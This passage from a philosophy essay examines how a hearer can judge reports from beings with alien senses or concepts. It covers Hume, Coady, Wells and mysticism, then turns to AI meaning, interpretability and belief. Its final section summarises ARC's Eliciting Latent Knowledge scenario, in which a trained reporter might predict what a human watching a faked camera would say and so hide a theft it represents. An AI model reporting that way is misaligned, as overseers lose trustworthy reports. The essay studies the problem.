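The pupil might therefore tell us that "Socrates is wise" is an excellent thing to say and still deny that it is true. Whether the pupil would be right depends on how the two languages relate to reality. Eklund distinguishes three possibilities in *Alien Structure and Themes From Analytic Philosophy*, and they would call for different verdicts.

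| How the languages relate to reality | Correct verdict on "Socrates is wise" |
|---|---|
| Only one of them can express truths. | If that one is the aliens', useful but not true |
| The same features of reality make the sentences of both true. | True, in a different notation |
| Reality contains both kinds of structure. | True, because of a structure that the aliens' language doesn't present |

Humans' success in dealing with the world might suggest that it consists of objects with properties, but equally successful aliens could make the same argument for whatever structure their sentences need. If success is evidence of truth, it counts in favour of both languages, and so against the first possibility. Eklund is less worried about that possibility than most people would be. He adds that only some parts of reality, such as part of mathematics, might have alien structure, in which case our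 everyday sentences could still be true.

The pupil also has a simpler way to accept what we say. Frank Ramsey argued in 1925 that "Socrates is wise" and "Wisdom is instantiated by Socrates" express the same proposition. If he was right, the division into subject and predicate may belong to our sentences rather than to what they are about. The pupil could then agree that Socrates is wise and reject only the theory that reality consists of objects with properties. Most people who call someone wise have never considered that theory, so it would be odd to count it as part of what they claim.

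If it isn't part of the claim, the pupil can judge the claim by checking when it holds, and premise 2 of the sceptical argument is false even for a speaker of a thoroughly alien language. If it is part of the claim, both we and the pupil will have to settle a question in metaphysics before we can say whether Socrates is wise.

### Beings whose logic contradicts ours

The explorer's hosts build sentences differently, but nothing in the story suggests that they reason badly. In the foreword to *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), the logician Gottlob Frege imagined beings whose laws of thought contradict ours. He was attacking the view that logic describes how people's minds happen to work, which implies that one set of laws is valid for those beings and another for us. Frege said he would call their condition a new kind of madness. *Gottlob Frege*, a collection of quotations, includes his reason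 from the same book: "Being true is different from being taken as true". For Frege, the laws of logic are laws of truth, so they don't vary with what anyone accepts.

A being can reject some of our logical laws without being mad. Most logicians accept that every statement either is true or has a true negation, which is called the law of excluded middle. Intuitionists, who tie truth in mathematics to proof, don't. They won't assert that either every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes or some even number above 2 is not, because nobody has proved either. But the two sides can follow each other's reasoning. For statements built up with "and", "or", "if" and "not", classical logicians, who accept the law, can prove a statement exactly when intuitionists can prove that its denial is false. An intuitionist can therefore check a classical proof by putting "It is false that it is false that"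 in front of the conclusion.

James Conant discussed beings who share none of our logical laws in a 1991 paper, which became the centre of a book by him and his critics. Spinelli's review of the book, *Sofia Miguens (Ed.): The Logical Alien*, sets out the main argument. On this argument, some logical laws, such as the law that a statement and its negation can't both be true, are part of what makes something a thought, so whatever goes on in a being that doesn't conform to them is not thinking.

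Conant favours the view that there was never a real question whether logically alien beings are possible, although they may seem simply impossible. To say that something is impossible, we have to grasp what it would be. We can grasp what a story about a talking horse describes, even though it happens to be false. With logically alien thought, we only seem to grasp what the story describes, and there is no thought for us to affirm or deny.

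Spinelli thinks this depends on assuming that to grasp a thought, we must grasp what the world would be like if it were true and if it were false. He offers an alternative from the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who distinguished nonsense from absurdity. "But or home" is nonsense and expresses no thought. "Round square" is absurd, but we understand it well enough to wonder whether there are any round squares and to explain why there can't be. In the same way, we could think about logically alien thought and conclude that it is impossible.

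Mathematics gives Spinelli's side some support. To prove that the square root of 2 isn't a fraction, we suppose that it is and derive a contradiction, and students seem to understand the supposition. Conant could reply that they understand it because they can work out what follows from it by the usual laws of logic. If we suppose that those laws fail, we can't work out what follows from anything. This difference is real, but it may show only that we can't say much about how such beings would think. Some contributors to the book disagree with Conant on other grounds. Barry Stroud, for example, doubts that anyone can explain necessary truths.

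Frege's beings would be useless as assessors even if we can conceive of them. Suppose one of them has no law against contradictions and tells the host that her two tomatoes match. It could also tell her that they don't, so she would learn nothing from its answer. Some human philosophers accept a few contradictions, such as that "This sentence is false" is both true and false. But if one of them told the host that her tomatoes match, she could safely assume that the philosopher wouldn't also say they don't.

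## Judging a report about what one cannot perceive

Other hearers can't check a report as easily as the host, who can look at her tomatoes. John Locke tells of a Dutch ambassador who entertained the King of Siam with descriptions of Holland. The king believed him until he said that the water there sometimes got so hard in cold weather that people walked on it, and that it would bear an elephant. The king answered that he had believed the other strange things because the ambassador seemed a sober, fair man, but that he was now sure the ambassador was lying.

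The king at least understood the claim, because he knew what water, hardness and elephants were. A sightless visitor who hears that a tomato is red may not even understand what is being claimed. Locke thought that words could never give anyone a wholly new simple idea. He argued that if God showed a man what creatures on Jupiter or Saturn perceive through a sixth sense, the man could no more describe it to us than we could describe a colour to someone born blind.

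### Ice in a hot country

In *Of Miracles* (1748), Hume wrote that an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost "reasoned justly", although he was wrong. Hume thought we trust witnesses only because we have found that their reports usually match the facts. When a report is very unlike anything we have experienced, our experience of the world gives us a reason to doubt it despite our trust in witnesses.

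Hume also argued that testimony is hardly ever enough to establish a miracle, because uniform experience counts against it. The prince's case was a problem for this argument, since his experience of liquid water was uniform too. Hume replied that ice lay outside the prince's experience rather than contradicting it. The people of Sumatra have always seen water stay liquid in Sumatra, so a frozen river there would be a prodigy. But they have never seen water in Russia in winter, so they can't be sure what it does there. They would still need strong testimony, because water stays liquid as it cools and then suddenly turns hard at freezing point, which they could hardly predict from what they had seen.

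*The "Indian Prince" in Miracle Arguments of Hume and His Predecessors* (1998) traces how Hume's early critics attacked this distinction, objecting that miracles are no more contrary to our experience than ice was to the prince's. One of them, George Campbell, pointed out that everyone has seen living things die and that a resurrection only reverses this change, whereas the prince had never come across anything like ice. A believer could also say that a prophet's presence makes the circumstances special, just as the cold does in Russia.

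A defender of Hume could reply that anyone who travels to Russia in January can see the ice. That difference concerns whether people can check the report, not whether it contradicts the hearer's past experience. Hume's distinction helps separate a frozen river in Sumatra from one in Russia, but it is less useful when the hearer doesn't know which circumstances matter.

In *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), Earman objects to treating uniform experience as a complete proof. If uniform experience made the probability of an exception zero, no later evidence could raise that probability. Physicists have never confirmed a proton decay, yet they pay for experiments to look for one. Richard Price, a contemporary of Hume, held that if a solid has landed on the same face a million times, the probability that it will do so again is 1,000,001/1,000,002, not 1. Hume sometimes writes of weighing one proof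 against another, so he may not have meant that the probability of an exception is zero.

It is also unclear whose experience counts. O'Brien (2020), in *Humeanism and the Epistemology of Testimony*, reports that Campbell asked Hume how anyone could know what people have observed in every age and country except through testimony. Most of what the prince knew about water outside his own palace must have come from other people, so he wasn't simply weighing experience against testimony.

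Bayes's theorem gives a more exact way to weigh them. If H is a hypothesis and E is some new evidence, then

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)]

Suppose the king thinks there is 1 chance in 10,000 that water turns hard in Holland. He thinks the ambassador would certainly mention it if it were true, and that there is 1 chance in 100 that he would make it up if it were false. After hearing the report, the king should put the probability of hard water at about 1%, so he had good reason to doubt the ambassador but not enough to be sure he was lying. If a second traveller tells him the same thing, the probability rises to 50%, and a third brings it to 99%. These last two figures hold only if the king knows that the travellers didn't agree on the story beforehand.

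A single report can sometimes be enough to establish an improbable event. Price noted that people believe a newspaper when it prints the winning number in a huge lottery, though that number had only a tiny chance of winning. A misprint would have been very unlikely to produce exactly that number. It is much more likely that a traveller who wants to astonish a king would make up a story about water that can hold up an elephant.

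### Martians whose reports never match the facts

Hume thought we had learned from experience that testimony is generally reliable. C. A. J. Coady argued in *Testimony* (1992) that experience could never have taught us the opposite. He imagined Martians whose language we can partly translate, but whose apparent reports don't match the facts. Suppose one comes back from a full well and makes sounds that seem to mean "The well is dry", and another seems to say that a bridge has fallen when it hasn't.

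To discover that Martian reports are generally false, we would first have to identify some of their sounds as reports and work out what they meant. But if the sounds had no connection with the state of wells and bridges, we would have no clear reason to think they were reports about wells and bridges. They might be greetings or songs. If the Martians said "dry" only of full wells, we would change our translation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, Coady was building on Davidson's account of interpretation.

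Peter Graham objected that the members of a community could be honest and understand each other perfectly, yet still be unreliable. Poor perception or memory might give them mostly false beliefs about anything outside their immediate surroundings. We could learn their word for "dry" by watching them handle cups and towels, then find that they were usually wrong about whether the well was dry.

Graham seems to be right that we could identify these reports. We might see a Martian who had heard "The well is dry" set off with a spade instead of a bucket, and the speaker apologise when the Martian found water there. Coady could still say that such a practice would not last long, because nobody would keep asking about the well if the answers were useless.

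Charles Pigden's *Review of Coady, C.A. J. Testimony* limits the argument further. Pigden imagines a community that always lies to outsiders about its religion. Anthropologists have no trouble understanding the lies, or the real beliefs once they discover them, and both could be false. Pigden notes that Coady concluded only that people who communicate must agree about what is evident and observable, not about what is theoretical or hidden.

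The visitor can therefore expect the host to be right about most things they can both perceive, but Coady's argument gives it no reason to trust her about things only she can perceive. The visitor also can't rely on her manner, as people often do when they judge a speaker. O'Brien discusses Elizabeth Fricker's view that a hearer should be alert to signs of untrustworthiness, such as confusion or nervousness, but a visitor from elsewhere wouldn't know what a nervous human looks like. It would do better to test what she says.

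### What is in the box

Suppose the host tells the visitor that she can perceive things without touching them. The visitor can test this without knowing what it is like to see. If she says there is a bowl on the top shelf, the visitor can reach up and feel for it. The Square in *Flatland* made a similar check when he found his tablet missing from a locked cupboard.

A closed glass box makes a better test. The visitor draws one of ten objects at random, puts it in the box and shuts the lid. The host, standing across the room, has to name the object. If she is guessing, she has a 1 in 10 chance of being right once and a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right four times in a row.

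Before the test, the visitor thinks there is 1 chance in 1,000 that she has the sense she claims, and that she would always be right if she did. If she names four objects correctly, the probability that she has the sense becomes

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.91

So four correct answers raise it from 0.1% to about 91%. But the visitor has assumed that she must either have the sense or be guessing. She might have an accomplice who knows which object is in the box, or recognise the sound that each object makes as it touches the glass. If there is 1 chance in 100 that she has a trick that works every time, the probability that she has the sense is

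0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01 + 0.989 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.09

The probability that the host has the sense is now only about 9%, and more of the same test will barely help. Even a million correct answers couldn't raise it above 1 in 11, because someone using the trick would answer correctly just as often as someone with the sense. The visitor needs a test that the trick would fail, such as putting felt on the bottom of the box and sending everyone else out of the house. If a trickster could then only guess, four more correct answers would raise the probability to about 99.9%.

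### Claims that the hearer can't check

The host also says that each object has a colour. Suppose the visitor has no instrument for measuring light and thinks anyone who can perceive objects at a distance has an 80% chance of also being right about colours. If a trick is impossible, the first test should raise its probability that the host has the sense and is right about colours from 0.08% to about 73% (0.8 × 0.91).

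Her success with the box therefore strongly supports what she says about colours. But it could never raise the probability above 80%, however many objects she named, because a host who saw shapes and made up the colours would name them equally well.

The philosopher C. D. Broad made a similar point in 1939 by imagining a race of blind people, a few of whom gradually gain sight. What the sighted few say about colours would be unintelligible to the others, but they could also tell the others what they would feel if they walked in a certain direction. Broad thought that correct predictions wouldn't prove the statements about colours, but would make it reasonable to think that those statements were probably right as well.

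The visitor could get more evidence by asking several hosts separately which tomatoes are red. If the hosts agree, they are probably responding to something in the tomatoes, but they might still misdescribe it. Sighted people agree that the Moon looks bigger near the horizon than overhead, even though its size doesn't change.

According to premise 1 of the sceptical argument, an assessor must grasp a claim's truth condition to judge whether the claim is true. But the visitor can have good reason to believe that "This tomato is red" is true while knowing almost nothing about redness except that humans detect it with their eyes. (People born blind usually know far more, because they have talked with sighted people all their lives.) If relying on a well-tested witness counts as judging, premise 1 is false. The sceptic could insist that judging means checking the claim oneself. But the argument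 would then be compatible with an outsider reasonably believing most of what humans say, which makes its conclusion much less worrying.

### The Country of the Blind

In H. G. Wells's story "The Country of the Blind" (1904), a mountaineer called Nunez falls into a remote valley in the Andes, where everyone has been blind for fourteen generations. The villagers have no word for "see". They believe the world is a hollow in the rocks with a smooth roof over it. Nunez remembers the proverb that the one-eyed man is king in the country of the blind, and expects to impress them.

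Nunez tries to prove that he can see by announcing that a man named Pedro is coming along one of the paths and will soon arrive, but Pedro turns onto another path and never gets there. Nunez then climbs a slope with one of the villagers and offers to describe what is happening among the houses. The villagers ask only about what is happening inside the houses, which have no windows, so he cannot answer.

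Both tests were badly designed. Nunez did see Pedro, but he predicted where Pedro would go next, which sight couldn't tell him. The second test asked about things that a sighted man couldn't see. Describing someone standing a few steps away wouldn't have helped much either, because the villagers can hear a person's slightest movement at that distance and would have suspected that Nunez was just listening.

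Nunez could have asked a villager to stand across a meadow and silently hold up some number of fingers. Correct answers would have been hard to explain by luck or good hearing. The test would also have challenged the village doctor's theory that Nunez's diseased eyes were irritating his brain. An irritated brain might explain why he talks about seeing, but not why he keeps getting the number right.

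The villagers' first doubts were as reasonable as the prince's, since sight lay outside their experience. But they were wrong to treat two failures as settling the matter without asking what a man with the claimed sense should be able to do. In a longer version that Wells published in 1939, Nunez sees that part of the mountainside is about to collapse and warns the villagers, who don't believe him. They might have been saved if they had given him a fair test with fingers months earlier.

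### Mystical reports

Some people say they have perceived God, or the unity of all things, in prayer or meditation. In *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), William James found that such experiences seem to give people knowledge they can't put into words. He concluded that mystics are entitled to trust their experiences but that nobody else has a duty to accept them.

Broad was more willing to treat mystical experiences as evidence for other people. He thought that if mystics from different places and traditions agree, it is reasonable to suppose that they are in contact with something real, unless there is a positive reason to think otherwise. He compared mystics with heavy drinkers who see rats or snakes. The drinkers also agree with one another, but other people in the room would notice real rats, so we have good reason to think that the drinkers are deluded. Mystics don't usually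 claim to perceive things that other people would notice if they were there.

This protects the mystics from one objection but raises another. If nothing that outsiders observe could count against a report, it is hard to see what they could observe in its favour. Suppose that fasting, expectation and religious training would lead people to report the same experiences whether or not God existed. The reports would then be equally likely on either hypothesis, so by Bayes's theorem no number of them would change the probability that God exists. James also pointed out that mystics disagree with each other more than their admirers suggest.

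In *Perceiving God* (1991), William Alston argued that the demand for checks unfairly judges religious experience by the standards of sense perception. Nobody can show that the senses are reliable without using them, and we accept some reports that we can't check by perceiving the same thing. If a woman says that she feels slightly anxious, nobody else can look inside her mind to check. Alston added that Christians have their own tests for a report, such as whether it fits the Bible and Church tradition, and whether the person becomes more loving. He accepted that other religions, with their own experiences and tests, weaken the case for relying on any one religion.

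Alston's reply helps the mystic more than the outsider. Most people have felt anxious, and they can observe that someone who reports anxiety before an exam often sleeps badly. An outsider can observe that a mystic has become kinder, but a false belief could also make someone kinder. The other tests are useful only to people who already trust the tradition.

A mystic might answer that outsiders could find out for themselves after years of practice. Similarly, in O'Brien's example, a beginner at wine tasting has to trust an expert called Jancis before learning to taste the differences she describes. But Jancis could also convince someone who never learns to taste them. That person could pour three glasses, two from the same bottle, and ask her to pick the odd one out. If she were only guessing, she would have 1 chance in 729 of being right six times in a row. Without a comparable test, an outsider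 can think a mystic is being reasonable and still have no opinion about whether the report is true.

### Minds that understand more than we do

The reporters discussed so far have an extra sense or experience, but a reporter could also be much better at reasoning. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a future in which ten million digital minds, each taking up a 50-floor building of computers, spend a thousand years trying to understand the world. He distinguishes two ways we might defer to them.

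In *concrete* deference, we assume the other beings could answer our questions better than we can, for example about which drugs cure which cancers or how a minimum wage affects unemployment. In *sublime* deference, we assume they think about things we can't conceive of and might have dropped our questions altogether. Carlsmith notes that people in 1500 might have expected us to know the best techniques for exorcism by now. He thinks we should defer in both ways, because some of our concepts are good enough to last. We still talk about rocks, for example, even though we understand them much better than cavemen did.

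We can often check an answer that requires us to defer on a concrete matter. We can try a drug, or have a computer verify each step of a proof that an AI system found and no human has followed. It is harder to judge an answer that implies our question rests on a false assumption. Suppose someone from 1500 asks a modern doctor which exorcism would stop his brother's seizures. She tells him that there are no demons and gives him some pills. If the seizures stop, he has good reason to trust her about seizures but weaker reason to give up believing in demons, since he could suppose that the pills drove the demon away. He would have better evidence against demons if she could also predict which head injuries cause seizures, which he cannot do with his theory.

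Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) suggests that a greater mind could work out a great deal about a world it had barely observed. In an imaginary future where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. After about seven weeks they have sent 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid of 256 rows, each containing 512 groups of 32 bits. Scientists spend years narrowing the possibilities to two main theories. Either the grid shows objects in five-dimensional space, or it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern that changes step by step according to fixed rules.

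Ten years later, a second grid arrives. It fits small movements in the five-dimensional space but looks nothing like the next step of any leading automaton. The scientists then work out much of the physics of the senders' world, and make only one major change to their account when the third grid arrives.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his observations. He says a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that one more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. Even with this limit, 20 bits could, in the best case, pick out one hypothesis from about a million.

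The main objection is that many hypotheses fit the same data, however clever the person considering them. In three frames from an ordinary webcam, an apple falls about two centimetres. Over that distance, the predictions of Newton and Einstein differ by less than the width of an atom, so nobody could tell from the video which is right. Yudkowsky claims only that general relativity would be under consideration, which is compatible with this. But considering a hypothesis is different from knowing that it is true. In his own story, some of the best minds on Earth could not decide between the two theories until the second grid arrived.

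Yudkowsky could answer that a superintelligence would prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits. In Solomonoff induction, the ideal method he mentions, a hypothesis is simpler if a shorter computer program can generate its predictions. But the length of the program depends on the programming language, just as whether "green" or "grue" seems simpler depends on which words we start with. The choice of language matters less as data accumulates, but his claim is about what a mind could do with very little data. And if two hypotheses make the same predictions about everything anyone could observe, no amount of data will separate them.

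A less intelligent listener can therefore ask for a prediction on which the rival hypotheses disagree. Suppose a greater mind had told Isaac Newton that starlight passing close to the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, about twice what his own theory implies for particles moving at the speed of light. Newton couldn't have followed the mathematics, but he would have understood that a star near the Sun should look slightly out of place during an eclipse. No telescope of his time could have measured the shift, and astronomers first tested the prediction in 1919. Newton would have had to judge the claim by how often the mind had been right about things he could check, and by whether a mind with the wrong theory of gravity would have been right just as often.

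## Whose concepts fix what an AI system believes

Newton could at least have understood the greater mind's prediction, because it was about where a star would appear. But much of what an AI system contains is numbers rather than words, and someone has to work out what those numbers mean before anyone can check whether they agree with the facts.

AlphaGo, the program that beat the top Go player Lee Sedol in 2016, had a component that estimated who would win from a given position. Its engineers trained this component to predict the results of games the program played against itself. Suppose it gives Black a 70% chance in some position, and Black then wins 700 of a thousand games that copies of the program play from there. Later, a mathematician proves that White can always win from that position by playing perfectly. The 70% was exactly right if it meant how often Black would win games between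 copies of the program, but badly wrong if it meant Black's chance under perfect play, which is zero.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine that a bank refuses a mortgage to a woman called Lucie because an AI system, SmartCredit, has given her a score of 550. The bank tells her that the number represents how creditworthy she is, and she asks what makes it mean that. SmartCredit was trained to match the scores that human assessors had given to millions of earlier applicants, so 550 might mean that Lucie is a poor risk, or that an assessor would have called her one. If the assessors were unfair to people like Lucie, the score could match the judgment they would have made even though it misrepresents her creditworthiness.

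### Contents that humans don't express

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, ask whether an AI system's states could have meanings that no human words have. Suppose a commentator says that AlphaGo gave up a few stones for influence, meaning that its other stones were well placed to affect the rest of the board. Influence is a human player's concept, and the program may be responding to something that overlaps with it but that no player has ever had a word for.

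*Alien content* is content that humans do not or cannot express. An *alien metasemantics* is a way of acquiring meaning unlike the way human words and thoughts acquire theirs. A system could have either without the other. For example, it might have the familiar thought that it is snowing, but that thought might get its meaning in a very unfamiliar way.

Cappelen and Dever imagine a community where people are dying younger than they used to, and nobody knows why. Researchers give an AI system medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic records. It finds a pattern that links some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The cause could be a disease that nobody has named, which doctors could add to their list. Or the cause could cut across categories like "disease" and "violence", so that doctors wouldn't know what sort of thing to look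 for. Even then, they would know that the system was sorting things by whether they had some feature.

If the designers of a system that draws maps let it keep changing its methods, it might combine distance, time and politics in a single layout, with symbols that mean something only in relation to all the others. Cappelen and Dever would not be surprised if nobody could read the result.

Cappelen and Dever's example of an alien metasemantics is GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that learned partly from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Perhaps the meaning of GPT-3's sentence "snow is white" depends on how Common Crawl extracts and stores text. This sounds odd, and some proposals of this kind are clearly absurd, such as the claim that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing because the position of its quartz crystals determines what it says. They answer that whatever gives something meaning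 must explain why it has one truth condition rather than another, which the position of quartz crystals can't do.

That answer works only for contents that have truth conditions. For stranger contents, they suggest asking what contents are for. One purpose is to let us assess how well someone acts. Suppose an AI system guides the economy, and we can make sense of its successes and failures only by taking its outputs to stand for probabilities over strategies in a game. That would be a reason to think its outputs mean those probabilities. If the system had nothing like action either, we could ask what action is for, and they see no limit in principle to how many such steps we might need.

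Eklund doubts that explanations of meaning come in successive levels. If one fact makes a word mean what it does, a second fact makes the first do so, and so on without end, then meaning depends on an infinite chain of facts, which many philosophers think is impossible. He prefers a single general theory of meaning that covers every possible language, with theories of particular languages as special cases. Knowledge maximisation, which Cappelen and Dever place one level up, might just be part of that general theory.

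Eklund also thinks philosophers didn't need AI to show that theories of meaning are too focused on humans. Davidson had already imagined Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person that forms by chance. Swampman seems to have thoughts, so a theory that says thoughts require an evolutionary history seems wrong. An AI system is a weaker example, because a critic can say that we treat it as having thoughts only because doing so is convenient. Eklund seems right on both points, but nobody yet has the general theory he wants, so an engineer looking at SmartCredit still has to decide which human theories to adapt.

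### Building a bridge or learning the word

If a content has no human equivalent, translation in the ordinary sense is impossible. Cappelen and Dever propose two substitutes, *bridging* and *integration*.

Bridging means finding a content of our own that corresponds to the alien one closely enough to be useful. One example is "ouch", which on one view expresses pain without stating anything. A listener who understood only statements could treat it as "I am in pain". He would be slightly wrong about what the speaker was doing, but he would still know when the speaker needed help. A bridge can also capture only part of a content, as a description of a painting does.

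Integration means acquiring the content ourselves. Suppose the system that studied the early deaths flashes a red light whenever it finds the feature, and we call that feature "gloobish". We could let "gloobish" mean "having whatever feature makes the red light flash". That is easy, but we would learn as little from it as we learned about the alien word "flurg" from the word F. We could also try to make "gloobish" mean the feature itself by relying on the system, as someone who knows little about elms can use "elm" to mean elms by relying on experts. But relying on an expert may require thinking that the expert knows more than we do, and it is unclear whether the system knows anything.

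A doctor with only the easy definition could still check some claims about being gloobish. If people who set off the light live to 60 on average and their neighbours live to 75, she can confirm that being gloobish predicts an early death. This is another problem for premise 2 of the sceptical argument, because she has checked a claim without having its main concept. But she can't catch the system making a mistake about who is gloobish, because she defines gloobish people as those who set off the light.

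### English sentences that might mean something else

Cappelen and Dever warn that these difficulties may also arise for a system that prints ordinary English. If a system prints "Lucie is high risk", we need a further argument to show that the output means that Lucie is high risk. If GPT-3's sentences meant anything, they might have expressed constraints on probabilities and had no truth conditions.

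Whether an AI system's answer is true can depend on whose concepts fix its meaning. Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of Australia and it prints "Sydney". The answer is false if it means what it would mean from a person, but it could well be true if it means only that "Sydney" is a likely next word in text of this kind.

Eklund considers a reason to think the difference might go deeper than single words. The philosopher Gabe Dupre, following Noam Chomsky, holds that humans learn language partly through inborn structures that serve only language. Systems like GPT-3 use general learning methods, so they probably process sentences differently. Their sentences might then look like English but have a different structure, or no structure of the kind human sentences have.

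Eklund calls this a speculation and points out problems with it. The systems combine words in ways we can explain only by distinguishing kinds of expression, much as grammar does. A general learner could also, in principle, come to use English sentences with exactly the structure they have for us. A language that AI systems developed on their own would be a better candidate, since nothing would have pushed it towards human grammar.

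### Words that come with their meanings

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) argues that language models use our words with our meanings, because the language existed before they did. He accepts that producing the right shapes isn't enough. An ant that happens to trace "Nero played while Rome burned" in the sand hasn't said anything about Nero. He uses two theories to explain why a language model is different from the ant.

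Gareth Evans held that a community's use of a name rests on a shared body of information. *Producers* have dealt with the thing named and can add to the information, while *consumers* only draw on it. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", yet we can all use it to talk about Aristotle. For Grindrod, a language model is a consumer of every name it uses, because it has absorbed much of the information that goes with each name but has never dealt with the things named.

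On the other theory, Ruth Millikan's, a word gets its meaning from the job that has kept people repeating it. People go on saying "rain" partly because it helps them tell each other about rain. A new use of the word has the same meaning if that history helps to explain why it occurred. The history helps to explain a language model's use of a word, but not the ant's, because the model's training consists of tracking how people have used words.

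If Grindrod is right, "Sydney" was a wrong answer. His view also fits how people use these systems, since someone who asks about Australia wants to know about Australia. But it leaves some words unexplained, such as "that", which often refers to whatever a speaker is pointing at or has in mind. A language model may be unable to point or to have anything in mind.

His argument doesn't extend to what goes on inside the model. Leading theories of mental content require an inner state to have a function that involves the world. Language models begin by learning to predict missing words, and Grindrod points out that a model could do this just as well with an elaborate invented language whose words referred to nothing. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière have suggested that later training could provide the required function, for example when people rate a model's answers for truth. Grindrod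 finds it odd that such a marginal stage would determine whether the model's inner states have meaning. But developers now rely on later training much more than they did when he wrote, which weakens his objection.

A man who reads a Finnish sentence aloud may say something true without believing or even understanding it. Similarly, we may be able to judge a language model's answers as ordinary English without knowing how the model represents the world.

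### A log of beliefs and goals

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sets out a programme of *propositional interpretability*, which means explaining AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes. These are states like believing that it is hot outside, or wanting it to be. Chalmers argues that we need to know which propositions a system represents, not just which concepts are active in it. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". He adds that we also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, because believing that a war has started is very different from having a war as a goal.

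The aim is a *thought log*, a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square will win, then the goal of making that move. A complete log may be impossible, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or the Moon is made of cheese, and such additions are endless. Chalmers suggests recording only active or important attitudes.

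He takes the problem from David Lewis, who asked in 1974 how we could work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means from all the physical facts about him. Davidson's interpreter had only behaviour to go on. Nobody has ever had all those facts about a human being, whereas engineers can inspect nearly everything that happens inside an AI system. But they lack a theory for interpreting what they find.

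Most of the theories Chalmers considers rely on information, use or both. According to an information theory, a state represents whatever it reliably occurs with. According to a use theory, it represents whatever it leads the system to act on. Suppose a machine learns to sort tomatoes from examples in which every ripe tomato is red and every unripe one is green. If one of its states becomes active for every tomato that is red and ripe, information can't settle whether the state means "red" or "ripe". The machine puts these tomatoes in the box for today's customers, which favours "ripe" but is equally consistent with "fit to sell today". Chalmers says information theories work better for perception and use theories for abstract ideas like addition, though use often leaves several possible meanings. Many philosophers therefore combine the two.

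A system's surroundings may also help determine what it believes. Vera, the brain in the vat, could have the same inner states as someone who lives among trees, yet be thinking about a computer. Chalmers suggests that a log could often avoid this problem by using descriptions that fit either case, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water".

The difficulty is greater if the system has contents that no human sentence expresses. Lewis thought that each entry about Karl could quote a sentence of Karl's language or of ours. Chalmers says that some propositions may not be expressible in either, and that a log would then need new notation, which might capture them only imperfectly. An English entry would be a bridge in Cappelen and Dever's sense, and anyone relying on it would need to know that. The entry "The patient has something like an infection" is useful, but omitting "something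 like" could lead to the wrong treatment.

Some people deny that AI systems have minds, and therefore that they have beliefs to log. Chalmers replies that the project needs only something more general than belief. Even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal.

### When an inner state counts as a belief

We can use bets to find out what people believe. If someone would rather win a dollar if it rains than if it snows, she probably thinks rain is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model can't receive the dollar and may not care about it. They add that such models do little except produce text, though this is less true now that many operate other software. So they propose looking inside the model for a state that marks sentences as true or false, and give four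 conditions for treating it as a belief.

- **Accuracy:** the state is mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to be right.
- **Coherence:** its verdicts fit together. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it marks "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence makes no difference.
- **Uniformity:** we can read the state in the same way whatever the subject, whether that is cities or numbers.
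- **Use:** the model relies on the state when it works out what to say.

A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. The accuracy condition plays much the same role as the principle of charity, and a researcher, like an interpreter in a foreign country, should start with obvious matters. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring instead that beliefs be reasonable given the model's training, which would be closer to the principle of humanity. They rejected this because it is much harder to say which falsehoods a model should believe after reading most of the internet than to check whether it is right.

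Accuracy alone is a weak test of whether an AI system's internal state marks which claims are true, because researchers can use only claims whose truth is already settled. Among those, the true claims are nearly always the ones that most Westerners believe or that scientists accept. Coherence can also be tested on unsettled claims. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent state won't mark it as both even and odd. However, a state that marked what was true in some imaginary world would also be coherent.

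Even all four conditions together might not be enough to identify a belief about the facts. A state that tracked what scientists accept would be accurate about settled matters, fairly coherent, and uniform across the sciences, and a model that had learned to write like a scientist would use it. The state would differ from a belief about the facts mainly where scientists are wrong, and in those cases researchers don't have the right answers to test it with.

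The conditions also favour human concepts. Herrmann and Levinstein want the word "belief" to be useful to the people who apply it, so they don't count a state that functions as a belief if we can't interpret it. This is sensible for measurement, since researchers can't measure what they can't interpret. But it gives no reason to think that a system whose states don't meet the conditions has no view of the world. Nagel's Martians would make the same mistake if they denied that humans had definite experiences.

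### Translating or predicting the human

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described a closely related problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what will happen there, including what the camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system might represent the theft, but a person watching the screen would not notice it.

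Suppose the owners train a second program, the *reporter*, to use the system's inner states to answer questions such as whether the diamond is in the vault. They train it on cases where people have checked the answers. They hope it will become a translator, which reports what the system represents, but it could become a simulator, which predicts what a person watching the screen would say.

| Situation | Person watching | Translator | Simulator |
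|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is there, and the camera shows it. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The diamond is gone, and the camera shows an empty stand. | No | No | No |
| The diamond is gone, and a picture hides the empty stand. | Yes | No | Yes |

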